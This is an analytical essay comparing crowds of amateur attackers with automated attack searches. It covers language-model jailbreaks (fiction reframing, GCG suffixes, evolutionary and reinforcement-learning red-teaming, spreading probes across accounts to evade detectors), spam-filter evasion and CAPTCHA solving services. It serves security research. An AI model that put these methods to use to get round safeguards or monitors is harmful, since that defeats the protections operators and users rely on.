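# Amateur attackers as a search process against deployed AI models

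## How a crowd of attackers searches, and what it is compared with

Companies set their public AI models to refuse some requests, and outsiders keep looking for ways round the refusals. In a typical session, a hobbyist types a forbidden request into a chatbot, which politely refuses. The hobbyist then recasts the request as a scene in a novel. The chatbot writes the scene but leaves out the part the hobbyist wanted, so the next version keeps the novel and asks for less at a time. After an evening of these changes, one version works. The hobbyist posts it to a forum, where strangers shorten it, try it on other chatbots and report back.

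A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. People looking for jailbreaks work much as spammers and makers of game cheats long have. They try something, see what happens, keep what works and pass it on. Their combined efforts amount to an unplanned search through possible attacks. Computer scientists have also built automated searches for jailbreaks, which can be compared with the crowd's search by how quickly each repeats this cycle, what information guides it, and what kind of attack it ends up keeping.

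*Amateur attackers* attack a system without inside access or a professional security role. The category is not strict, since some spammers do it for a living and public contests attract security professionals as well as hobbyists. Amateurs target a *deployed model*, which is a model or a learned filter, such as a spam filter, that outsiders can use or must get past and that its owner can change. They have *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The *feedback channel* is whatever lets them know how an attempt went, which might be a refusal, a score, an email that arrives or an account that stops working.

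In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions set out to break 12 published defences for language models. They treat every attack, whether by a person or by software, as a loop of four steps. The attacker *proposes* one or more candidate inputs, *scores* them by trying them on the target, *selects* the promising ones, and *updates* whatever will produce the next batch. A *query* is one attempt sent to the target. An *iteration* is one full trip round the loop and may contain a single query or several hundred.

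The hobbyist's novel was a proposal, the incomplete scene was its score, keeping the novel was selection, and deciding to ask for less was the update. On a forum, the same steps are split among people who have never met. The *selection pressure* there, meaning whatever determines which attacks people keep and develop, may be votes, how easy an attack is to copy, or whether it still works after the owner's latest patch. This four-step description is loose enough to fit almost any method of trial and error, but it is useful for showing where methods differ.

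### Four ways to run the loop

Nasr and colleagues sort attacks into four families. Three of them are forms of *automated red-teaming*, the use of software to search for attacks.

| Family | What proposes | Feedback it needs | What a query costs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | A person's own ideas, and prompts copied from others | The reply, read by a person | Time and attention, sometimes an account | Black-box |
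| Gradient-based attack | The model's derivatives, which shortlist changes | A numerical loss | One run of the model on the attacker's hardware | Internals of the target or of a similar model |
| Evolutionary search | Random edits or a second language model, working from earlier attempts | A graded score, with text where possible | One call to the target, plus calls to the models that write and grade attacks | Black-box |
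| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model that is itself in training | A reward for each attempt | One call to the target, plus the computing that trains the attacker | Black-box; output probabilities help |

A *gradient-based attack* uses the model's internal derivatives to compute which change to the input helps most. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the standard example for language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the forbidden request as it stands and appends a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The attacker first fixes a target opening, a phrase in which the model agrees to the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. The quantity to push down is the loss

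L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix),

which falls as the opening becomes more likely.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 positions allow about 640,000 single-token swaps, too many to run the model on each. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would change the loss, and keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position. That leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidate swaps. GCG draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss and starts again from the new suffix. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) makes explicit that the gradient is used only to shortlist candidates. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) reports that the 512 model runs are the slowest part of each step.

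Searching for one 20-token suffix over 500 steps, at 512 queries per step, takes 256,000 queries. A person sending one prompt a minute, without sleep, would need almost six months to send that many.

No company would see those queries, though, because the attacker sends them to a private copy of an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The attacker then hopes for *transfer*, where an attack found on one target works on another. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models over 25 forbidden requests at once, looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across many requests. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 test requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, all models from 2023. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of an optimisation run and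 then began to fall, probably because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models.

In a small exercise in the same work, one author reworded by hand the requests that still failed on GPT-3.5, with 30 seconds for each, and got nearly all of them through. The machine-made suffix, found with a quarter of a million queries, was still attached, so the exercise shows that machine search and human rewording can complement each other, but not which works better.

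The benefit of gradients is clearer in attacks on images. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier 100 times with each of two methods. The attack that used gradients needed about 7 queries on average, while a random search without them needed about 63. Gradients are harder to use on text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token, and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. For that reason, Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and they used GCG against only one of their 12 defences.

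*Evolutionary search* doesn't use derivatives. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts, picks a few, alters them, tests the results and returns the good ones to the pool. In the version Nasr and colleagues built, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a sample of past attempts with their results and writes eight new candidates at a time. A second model grades each outcome from 1 to 10. The pool is a grid sorted by length and diversity that keeps only the best attempt in each cell, so that a single successful style cannot crowd out the others. The search was limited to 800 queries per scenario, while GCG uses 320 times as many on one suffix. However, the evolutionary search's queries go to the defended system, whose owner could notice them.

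*Reinforcement learning* trains the attacking model as it searches. The model sends a candidate attack, receives the reply and a score, reflects on them, and tries again, for five rounds. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 of these sessions, or 160 attempts, for each sample, and used the scores to adjust the attacking model's weights so that successful strategies became more common. Against one defence, the early attempts were all refused. Midway through training, the model produced a few that partly worked and quickly refined them. Because the method optimises only the score, it can also reinforce attacks that merely exploit the scoring formula. In one case, the model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence.

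People fit the loop less neatly because they can drop an approach and come back with an unrelated one. Nasr and colleagues included human attackers through an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed an attack into a text box, watched the target's reasoning and actions live, and then learned whether the attack had counted. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. This rule created selection pressure for short attacks, and contestants who had already won went back to trim theirs. On the scenarios both faced, the people as a group did better than the evolutionary search.

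### Yes-or-no answers and fuller ones

Much of the difference between a person and an algorithm is in how they score attempts. Nearly every early attempt against a decent defence fails, so an algorithm that learns only whether each attempt succeeded might score a thousand candidates at zero. It cannot tell a candidate that almost worked from one that never had a chance, so it might as well choose at random which to develop. Nasr and colleagues give this as their reason for not using a bare success flag in their evolutionary search. Their argument for this design is persuasive, but they did not measure the effect.

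Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application and sent each one 50 times, because the same attack can succeed on one try and fail on the next. They then showed GPT-4o pairs of similar attacks, one more successful than the other, and asked it to improve the instructions for writing attacks. Pairs chosen by success rate over 50 tries led to a larger improvement than pairs chosen by the result of a single try. The experiment tested only one model in one set-up, and measuring the success rates took 19,200 queries.

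A person who reads the reply learns more from a single query than a pass-or-fail score provides. A refusal over one word suggests a different next attempt from a refusal over the whole subject. If the reply goes along with a fictional frame but stops short, the frame is worth keeping. An instant, boilerplate refusal may mean that a separate filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything. These clues are uncertain, and the wording of a refusal can be misleading about its cause, but even a weak clue is more useful than a score of zero.

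Software can read replies too. The evolutionary search above passes the target's reply to the language model that writes the next attempt, so that the search doesn't have to rely on a bare success-or-failure flag. The distinction is therefore between attackers that read the reply and attackers that only count successes, and because of language models, software can now be either kind.

### Many attempts and many people

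Persistence alone goes a long way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.005, or one time in 200 on average, it takes about 139 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. The formula does not depend on who makes the attempts.

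Skill can also be unequal while the average success rate stays the same. If 1% of people succeed on half of their attempts and the other 99% never succeed, the average is still 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But one person picked at random who makes 139 attempts now has only about a 1% chance of succeeding, because only the skilled 1% can succeed. If 139 different people make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 50%. With 500 people making 10 attempts each, it is about 99%. A group of that size contains five skilled people on average and has less than a 1% chance of containing none, and a skilled person almost always succeeds within ten attempts.

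Adding people therefore has a different effect from adding attempts. More attempts by one person help only if that person could succeed at all, whereas more people raise the chance that someone who can is present. An *attack success rate* (ASR), which is successes divided by attempts, sessions or scenarios, hides this difference if it averages over everybody. Nasr and colleagues give this warning about their own contest, where much of the traffic may have come from beginners or from people resubmitting repeatedly. They also note that a machine's attempt and a person's attempt differ so much in cost that comparing raw counts can mislead in either direction.

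The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Two collections of attacks can have the same average success rate even if one has a few that work often and the other has many that work rarely. Freenor and colleagues point out that the two are no longer equivalent when the attacker can repeat each attack, and that an attacker with a limited budget has to balance trying new attacks against repeating old ones. The arithmetic also applies to algorithms, because a single run of an evolutionary search resembles one persistent person. Nasr and colleagues ran theirs once per scenario and expect that restarting it from scratch would have improved its results considerably.

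Real attempts are not independent. People learn as they go, which raises p. Once somebody posts a working attack, everyone who reads the post starts from a high p, and when the owner patches the hole, p may drop to zero for all of them at once. The calculation also leaves out that a crowd is harder to detect. Automated probing usually consists of many nearly identical queries in quick succession. When Eykholt and colleagues gave a hardened image classifier a detector that stored only the last 50 queries, the detector caught 93 of 100 gradient attacks and 87 of 100 random searches before they succeeded. But if a detector keeps a separate history for each user, attackers can spread their probes over many accounts so that no single history looks odd, as hobbyists on a forum do without intending to.

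### The argument that real attackers guess

Researchers had studied gradient-based attacks for years before anyone asked systematically whether criminals used them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that they mostly do not. The team, which included several employees of companies such as Meta and Norton, held that attackers treat their work as a business and choose the cheapest method that works, which is usually guesswork informed by experience.

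Their main evidence came from a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the authors looked through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the software. The tricks were old and simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 altered the styling of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it, while others left out the name or the logo.

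Nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. In the slides for their conference talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) therefore answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample was also limited to pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was harmless.

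The argument has support beyond that sample, because real systems often give attackers little feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook screened for spam with four layers of defence, the first of which looked for automation and so stopped rapid repeated querying. Blocked spammers could not tell which layer had stopped them. The response could come late, and the same post could get different responses at different times. An algorithm that needs a reliable number after every query would get little useful information from such a system, but a patient spammer with a hunch can still make progress.

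In a 2021 contest, entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. They received detailed feedback, a probability between 0 and 1 for every page submitted. Four teams beat all the detectors on all the pages, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The rules broke ties by fewest queries, so the team with 320 won, but a query count measures effort only if the attacker is short of queries. The winners were two Kaspersky scientists who took the full 42 days, saving their queries and watching their rivals, whereas the entrant with 608 was one person who had finished by day 12. The team with 9,982 had probably automated the work and may have spent the least human effort of all.

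Later work has mostly repeated the claim with little new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it freely. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes it as a reason to consider an attacker who runs GCG's loop without the gradient, choosing changes at random and keeping the best.

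The claim dates from December 2022, before GCG, and was always about what an attack costs. At that time, attackers could roughly choose between guessing by hand and using an algorithm that needed the model's internals or a great many queries. The evolutionary search described above needs no internals, makes at most 800 queries and uses a commercial language model to generate the guesses. An attacker who chooses the cheapest method that works may therefore no longer guess by hand.

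## Spammers against learned filters

By the early 2000s, many mail providers blocked spam with filters that had learned from examples, and spammers had to get past them. Most spammers worked for money, but like amateurs they had only black-box access to the filters and copied one another's tricks, often by using the same bulk-mailing software. Their attacks are also unusually well documented, because researchers have kept millions of their messages.

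### How a filter scores words

Many filters of that time used a method called *naive Bayes*. The filter counts how often each word turns up in known spam and in known legitimate mail. It is naive because it treats every word as separate evidence, whatever the words around it. For a new message, it starts from the general odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio per word:

odds of spam = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product, over all words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

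Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1, and that the filter blocks any message with odds above 10 to 1. The figures below are invented.

| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| discount | 8% | 2% | 4 |
| meeting | 1% | 4% | 1/4 |
| attached | 2% | 6% | 1/3 |
| Thursday | 1% | 2% | 1/2 |

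A message with "pills" and "discount" has odds of 20 × 4 = 80, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words at the bottom, the odds fall to 80 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 3.3, and the message goes through with its sales pitch intact.

The programmer Paul Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, pointed out that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. They tried both, padding their messages with innocent text and misspelling the names of drugs or breaking them up with punctuation.

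In practice, filters add the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same result. Each word then has a fixed weight. A word that helps one message get past the filter helps every other message by the same amount, so a spammer only has to find a good word once.

### How spammers learned what got through

The weights depend on the mail the filter has learned from, which the spammer can't see. A spammer needs some sign of which messages arrive to do better than guess at good words.

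At the big webmail services, the simplest way to test the filter was to open an account. Spammers kept sending test messages to their own accounts until they understood how to beat the filter, and only then mailed in bulk. Some continued to check those accounts during the campaign and changed their methods when messages stopped arriving.

Spammers also got feedback from delivery results. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam for its operators. Storm's central servers gave each computer a message template, a list of addresses, and lists of words and phrases used to make every message different. After working through the addresses, the computer reported a success or an error code for each one. A success meant that the receiving server had accepted the message, which might still have ended up in a junk folder.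 Spammers checked for this by mailing test accounts, and Kanich and colleagues did the same, using Storm to mail their own accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail.

A third source was the *web bug*, an image stored on the sender's server. When the recipient opens the message, the mail program fetches the image, and the sender learns that the message got through. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes using one against POPFile, a Bayesian filter, in work first presented in 2004. Without feedback, only 0.04% of the messages with added random words got through. Graham-Cumming then sent a single user 10,000 messages, each with random words and a web bug. Whenever a message got through, its added words were used to train the attacker's own Bayesian filter, which gradually learned what the user's filter would accept. This produced a small set of words that could get a spam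 past the user's filter.

In *spam classification breaker*, a February 2004 discussion on a Python mailing list, participants wondered why two of these words, "Berkshire" and "Marriott", counted as innocent. One suggested that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. If so, the words would be of little use against anyone else's filter. The attack had used 10,000 messages to get past one person's filter, and a spammer could have sent those messages to 10,000 other people instead.

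Graham-Cumming considered this attack impractical, and easy to stop by turning off remote images. The general advice was to let no feedback reach spammers. That works for a filter on one person's computer, but a webmail service can't fully follow it, because anyone can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox. A game company can delay its bans so that cheats don't know what gave them away, but a webmail service can't delay feedback in the same way because people expect their mail to arrive promptly.

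### How much feedback was worth

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much a spammer gains by being able to test messages. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight, but maximum entropy training sets the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

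Padding spam with random dictionary words made it more likely to be caught, because so many spammers already did this that a random word had become a mild sign of spam. Common English words helped spam get through, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. The best guesses were words that appeared much more often in public collections of ordinary text than in a public archive of spam.

An attacker who sends test messages learns only whether the filter blocks each one. A typical spam is so far over the threshold that adding any single word won't get it delivered, so these tests don't show which words help. Lowd and Meek got around this by starting with a legitimate message and turning it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocked it, which gave them a message just over the threshold. They could then add dictionary words to that message one at a time, and any word that got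 it delivered was a good word.

| How the attacker chose words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A few thousand tests made the attack much more effective, especially against the maximum entropy filter. Finding the best words instead of merely good ones took 16 to 20 times as many tests and roughly halved the number of words needed again. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

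The row for guessing overstates how well an attacker without feedback would do, because it shows the best word list for each filter. The list drawn from Reuters news articles needed only 112 words against naive Bayes, but 735 against the maximum entropy filter. The best list against the maximum entropy filter came from Usenet discussions and was the worst of the four against naive Bayes. A spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use, though a handful of test messages might have shown which one worked better.

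The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, at the same rate of false alarms. But it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who found those words needed only a few of them to get spam past the filter.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, their word lists reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, depending on the filter and the list. They then added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, with the spam disguised by the same lists, and gave these messages extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not it contained the added words. But the simulated spammer kept using the old list, whereas a real one could find a new list. This might require a few thousand test messages, but it need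 not take long because most of them can be sent at the same time. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding a new list.

They were less hopeful about deliberately making the filter's answers unreliable. If the filter sometimes gives a wrong answer at random, an attacker can repeat each test and take the majority answer, while legitimate users have to put up with the mistakes.

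### What made a trick worth keeping

A spammer doesn't need many customers. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that sending a million messages cost less than $80, and found that online pharmacies tended to pay commissions of around 40–50%. On a $100 order, the spammer earns $40 to $50, so two orders per million messages cover the cost of sending. By comparison, advertisers who use printed mail pay at least $250 per thousand letters and get responses from about 2% of recipients.

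Sales this rare determine which campaigns make money, but they are a poor guide to which wording works. If one version of a message brings in two orders per million and another brings in four, the worse version could easily get more orders by chance in a trial of a million each. Test accounts show much sooner whether a message gets delivered, so spammers could search quickly for messages that reached inboxes while learning more slowly whether anybody bought anything. Delivery and sales can conflict, since a message garbled enough to pass every filter will attract few buyers.

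Spam sent to Hotmail shows how quickly tricks could come and go. In 2003, 5% of it replaced ordinary letters with numerical codes that a mail program would display as letters. Legitimate mail rarely contains such codes, so the trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Breaking up words with invisible formatting tags was harder to detect because there were so many ways to do it, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

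Pu and Webb looked for such patterns more widely in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of hand-written rules, many of which check for one particular trick. Irwin and Friedman, who repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that Pu and Webb applied 495 of these rules to an average of 38,889 messages a month from a public archive. Of the 495 traits the rules checked for, 236 (48%) died out or nearly did, 64 (13%) persisted alongside the filters, and 195 (39%) fluctuated too much to fit either group.

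These proportions are uncertain. Pu and Webb did not publish their rules for sorting the curves, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Using a different collection of spam and a newer version of the filter, they found that 51% had died out and 31% had persisted. Both studies are also biased towards extinction, because people write a rule for a trick once it has become common, and a trick picked near its peak is likely to decline anyway.

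In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The version released in January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Within a year, spammers seem to have dropped many of the tricks it targeted.

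Individual tricks fared differently. Message identifiers that falsely imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and subject lines all in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Disguising words with HTML formatting also declined, which Pu and Webb attributed to better filters. But that decline began at the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin didn't add rules against the trick until June 2004, so if filters were responsible, they must have been other filters. Illegal characters in the subject line became more common, rising from about 1% of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule against them to about 5% afterwards.

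Spammers keep doing some things that filters detect, partly because SpamAssassin adds up points from all its rules and blocks a message only when the total passes a threshold, usually 5. A trick that adds a point or two can still work if the rest of the message is clean. Some of the persistent traits were also probably never tricks. Of the ten that Calais Guerra and colleagues list, five concern the greeting that the sending computer sends to the receiving server. A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals, but the greeting may reveal an infected home computer whatever the message says.

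Many spammers also used outdated methods. In 2010 the newest version of SpamAssassin worked best on about 60% of spam, and older versions did better on the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were still using old software or still believed in old methods. An earlier analysis by Sullivan, which they cite, concluded from 2,500 messages that spam changes slowly. This may be because most spam can stay much the same even while a few spammers invent new tricks.

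### The contest as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic attempt to model this contest mathematically, as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost for the adversary, and getting the message through brings a gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that together move the log odds across the classifier's threshold, and makes them only if their total cost is less than the gain.

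In the example with the pills, the spammer has to divide the odds by at least 8 to bring them down from 80 to 10. "Meeting" and "attached" together divide them by 12. If the spammer wants to add as few words as possible, the best plan is to add those two and leave out "Thursday". The classifier can compute the same plan, so it can estimate how likely an innocent-looking message is to be disguised spam and adjust its decision accordingly.

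The model's main assumption is that each side knows everything relevant about the other, including every weight in the filter. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could make a rough guess. For a spammer, however, finding out the weights is most of the work. The adversary in the model already knows what Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to discover about one mailbox. The model also concentrates on a single move by each player, while real spammers and filters keep responding to each other.

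It also has only one adversary. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter tuned to a single imagined opponent's latest tricks may start letting old tricks through, and they suggest combining old filters with new ones.

### What language models change

Lowd and Meek did not think a filter could catch good-word attacks by looking for strings of unrelated words, because a spammer could copy paragraphs from the internet that contained the right words, or use a language model to write sentences around them. The second method was the more sophisticated one in 2005, but as of 2026 any spammer with access to a chatbot can use it, and can also have the chatbot rewrite the sales pitch without the words that filters penalise.

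Filters can use language models too, to judge what the sender wants the reader to do. This is harder to disguise than vocabulary, since a spammer selling pills has to mention them somehow. But a provider that wants a model to read all incoming mail has to pay for every message. Sending spam costs only $80 per million messages, which leaves little money for writing each one separately, but a spammer can avoid most of that expense by having a model write one version and sending it to thousands of people.

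## CAPTCHAs: breaking the test or paying people to solve it

Spammers need webmail accounts to test filters and send mail, and webmail providers want a person behind every account. The usual check at sign-up is a *CAPTCHA* (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart), a puzzle that a computer can generate and grade but supposedly can't solve, while most people can. For years, visitors had to type the distorted letters and digits shown in a picture.

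A CAPTCHA gives an attacker much better feedback than a spam filter does. The site accepts or rejects each answer within seconds, and after a wrong answer it usually just shows another puzzle. An attacker can also do most of the work where the site's owner can't see it, by downloading a few hundred puzzles, typing in the answers by hand and testing a program on them as often as necessary. Clear right-or-wrong feedback helps a person debugging a program as much as it helps a program that learns from examples.

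A program that solves only 1% of puzzles is still useful because each attempt takes little effort. *Captcha Robustness* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2011) reports that designers therefore commonly aimed to keep programs to a success rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

### Breaking the distorted text

By the mid-2000s, neural networks could read at least 95% of single characters, even badly warped ones. *Segmentation*, or finding where one character ends and the next begins, was much harder for a computer, and Microsoft built its CAPTCHA around that difficulty. Each puzzle had eight characters and random arcs that a program could easily mistake for parts of letters.

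In the summer of 2007, Yan and El Ahmad of Newcastle University downloaded 100 of these puzzles and looked for regularities. They reported in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008) that the arcs tended to have few pixels and lie near the edge of the picture, and that, unlike an A or an 8, they never enclosed a space. Their program used these clues to delete the arcs. Since every puzzle had eight characters, it could then estimate which of the remaining shapes were characters stuck together, and it cut those into equal parts. It correctly separated all eight characters in 92% of 500 new puzzles, taking about 80 milliseconds per puzzle.

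They did not build the second half of the solver, which would read the characters. Assuming 95% accuracy per character, they estimated that a complete solver would succeed on 0.92 × 0.95^8, or about 61%, of puzzles. Even if this estimate were ten times too high, the true rate would still be about 600 times the target.

A variant of the program segmented 77% of Yahoo's puzzles, and the original segmented 12% of Google's. Yahoo withdrew its scheme, and Google seems to have fixed the weakness.

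The method took more patience than computing power, and a determined hobbyist could have found it. Some people outside universities were trying to break CAPTCHAs. A website called PWNtcha listed about a dozen simpler schemes as broken, and a Russian security team claimed a 35% success rate against Yahoo's CAPTCHA. Neither published its methods, so the detailed record comes mostly from academics, who had no more access to the systems than anyone else.

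Most large sites then replaced arcs and lines with letters pushed together until they overlapped, which worked for several years. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) presented a general way around this defence. The team included employees of Google, which ran one of the CAPTCHAs they attacked.

Earlier solvers cut up the picture in one way before reading any letters, so a bad cut ruined the answer. The new program tried many possible cuts, scored how closely each piece resembled a known letter, and chose the answer by a vote among the best-scoring sequences. With the same settings for every scheme, it solved 55% of Baidu's puzzles, 51% of eBay's and CNN's, 28% of Wikipedia's, 22% of reCAPTCHA's (33% in the paper's abstract) and 5% of Yahoo's. An earlier attack designed for the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA solved 40% of that version's puzzles, compared with the new program's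 23%, but none of CNN's.

Redesigning a puzzle did not always help. When Baidu switched to hollow letters, the program's success rate rose from 39% to 55%.

Bursztein and colleagues also tested whether sites could stop the program by crowding the letters further. They tried eight different spacings on both people and the program, giving people 16,000 puzzles in all. At a spacing tight enough to bring the program's success close to zero, people would solve fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

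### Hiring people instead

Commercial attackers had largely stopped trying to solve the puzzles with software well before then. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums. Its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages. The makers of those packages changed their CAPTCHAs, and by June 2010 Xrumer could solve only one of the major ones. A reCAPTCHA solver that Jonathan Wilkins had written as a proof of concept became outdated even sooner. It could solve 18% of the puzzles in use when it made the news in December 2009, but reCAPTCHA had new ones by late January.

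A spammer writes something new and the filter has to recognise it, but with CAPTCHAs the site makes the new puzzles and the attacker has the harder job of recognising them. The site can also detect a popular solver from the change in the overall share of correct answers.

Motoyama and colleagues considered a software solver that costs $10,000 to develop and gets 30% of puzzles right, when workers will solve 1,000 puzzles for 50 cents. They calculated that the solver would have to produce 20 million correct answers, from over 65 million attempts, before it became cheaper than the workers. The owner of one solving service, who had tried using software, told them, "It is a big waste of time."

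Xrumer added support for human solvers in August 2009. The attacker's program uploads the puzzle to a solving service, a worker types the answer into a web page, and the program gets the answer back in time to use it. The attacker no longer has to look for a weakness in the puzzle, and workers can read any new puzzle that the site's customers can read.

To measure how well this worked, Motoyama and colleagues sent puzzles from reCAPTCHA and 25 popular websites to eight services, one every five minutes, for up to 133 days. They also signed up as workers. So as not to help any spammers, they never solved the puzzles that arrived, but sent them back to the same service as paying customers. Five of the eight services show the range:

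| Service | Price per 1,000 | Wrong answers (median) | Response time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 12.4% | 9.6 seconds |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 13.3% | 12.8 seconds |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 10.3% | 17.1 seconds |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 19.9% | 14.1 seconds |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 11.3% | 9.4 seconds |

Antigate looks slightly faster than it is because the researchers bid $2 to get priority. Still, paying more did not reliably get better answers to ordinary puzzles.

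ImageToText, the most expensive service, coped best with an unfamiliar CAPTCHA. When the researchers made up a puzzle that asked for the letters next to pictures of cats, its workers got 40% right on average and improved over the 12 days of the test. The next best service got 20% right. Microsoft started using a cat-and-dog puzzle on one of its sites in December 2009, and within about five weeks DeCaptcher was selling answers to it at $4 per thousand.

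The workers were amateurs in the sense that they had no security role, and they earned very little. Typical pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to 75 cents in 2010. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that one worker site had a help page on how to earn more by recruiting other solvers.

### What the price measures

The price of an answer is a useful measure of a CAPTCHA's strength because defenders can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. It also covers every method for sale, whether or not the defender knows how it works. The advertised price understates the real price because some answers are wrong or arrive too late. If a service charges $2 per thousand answers and 70% are usable, the real price is $2 / 0.7, or $2.86 per thousand usable answers.

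Motoyama and colleagues applied this to spam, using an estimate from the study of the Storm network that each message earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand puzzles, a CAPTCHA costs the spammer $0.001 per account, which takes 100 messages to recover. A provider that closes accounts before then makes the spam unprofitable, even though the CAPTCHA stops nobody who is willing to pay. The earnings estimate comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam, so the 100 messages are only a rough guide.

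The market price of solving CAPTCHAs can overstate or understate how hard they are to solve. Someone with a good private solver may pay much less than the market rate. And the fall in wages between 2007 and 2010 doesn't show that the puzzles had become easier, because the services had been moving their recruitment from Eastern Europe to poorer countries in Asia. The same cautions apply to other defences that people sell ways to bypass, such as anti-cheat systems in games, which some cheats sold by subscription can evade.

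The price of a ready-made account is often more informative than the price of solving a CAPTCHA, because it reflects all of a site's defences. After Google began requiring a text-message check for suspicious sign-ups, Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand, reportedly became hard to find at any price.

### AI agents and picture puzzles

As programs got better at reading text, sites moved to pictures. The best-known puzzle, from Google's reCAPTCHA, shows a grid of photos and asks the user to pick every square that contains a given object, such as a bus. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that a solver built by Plesner and colleagues in 2024 passed every session. But the solver needed 14,000 labelled training photos and recognised only 13 kinds of object.

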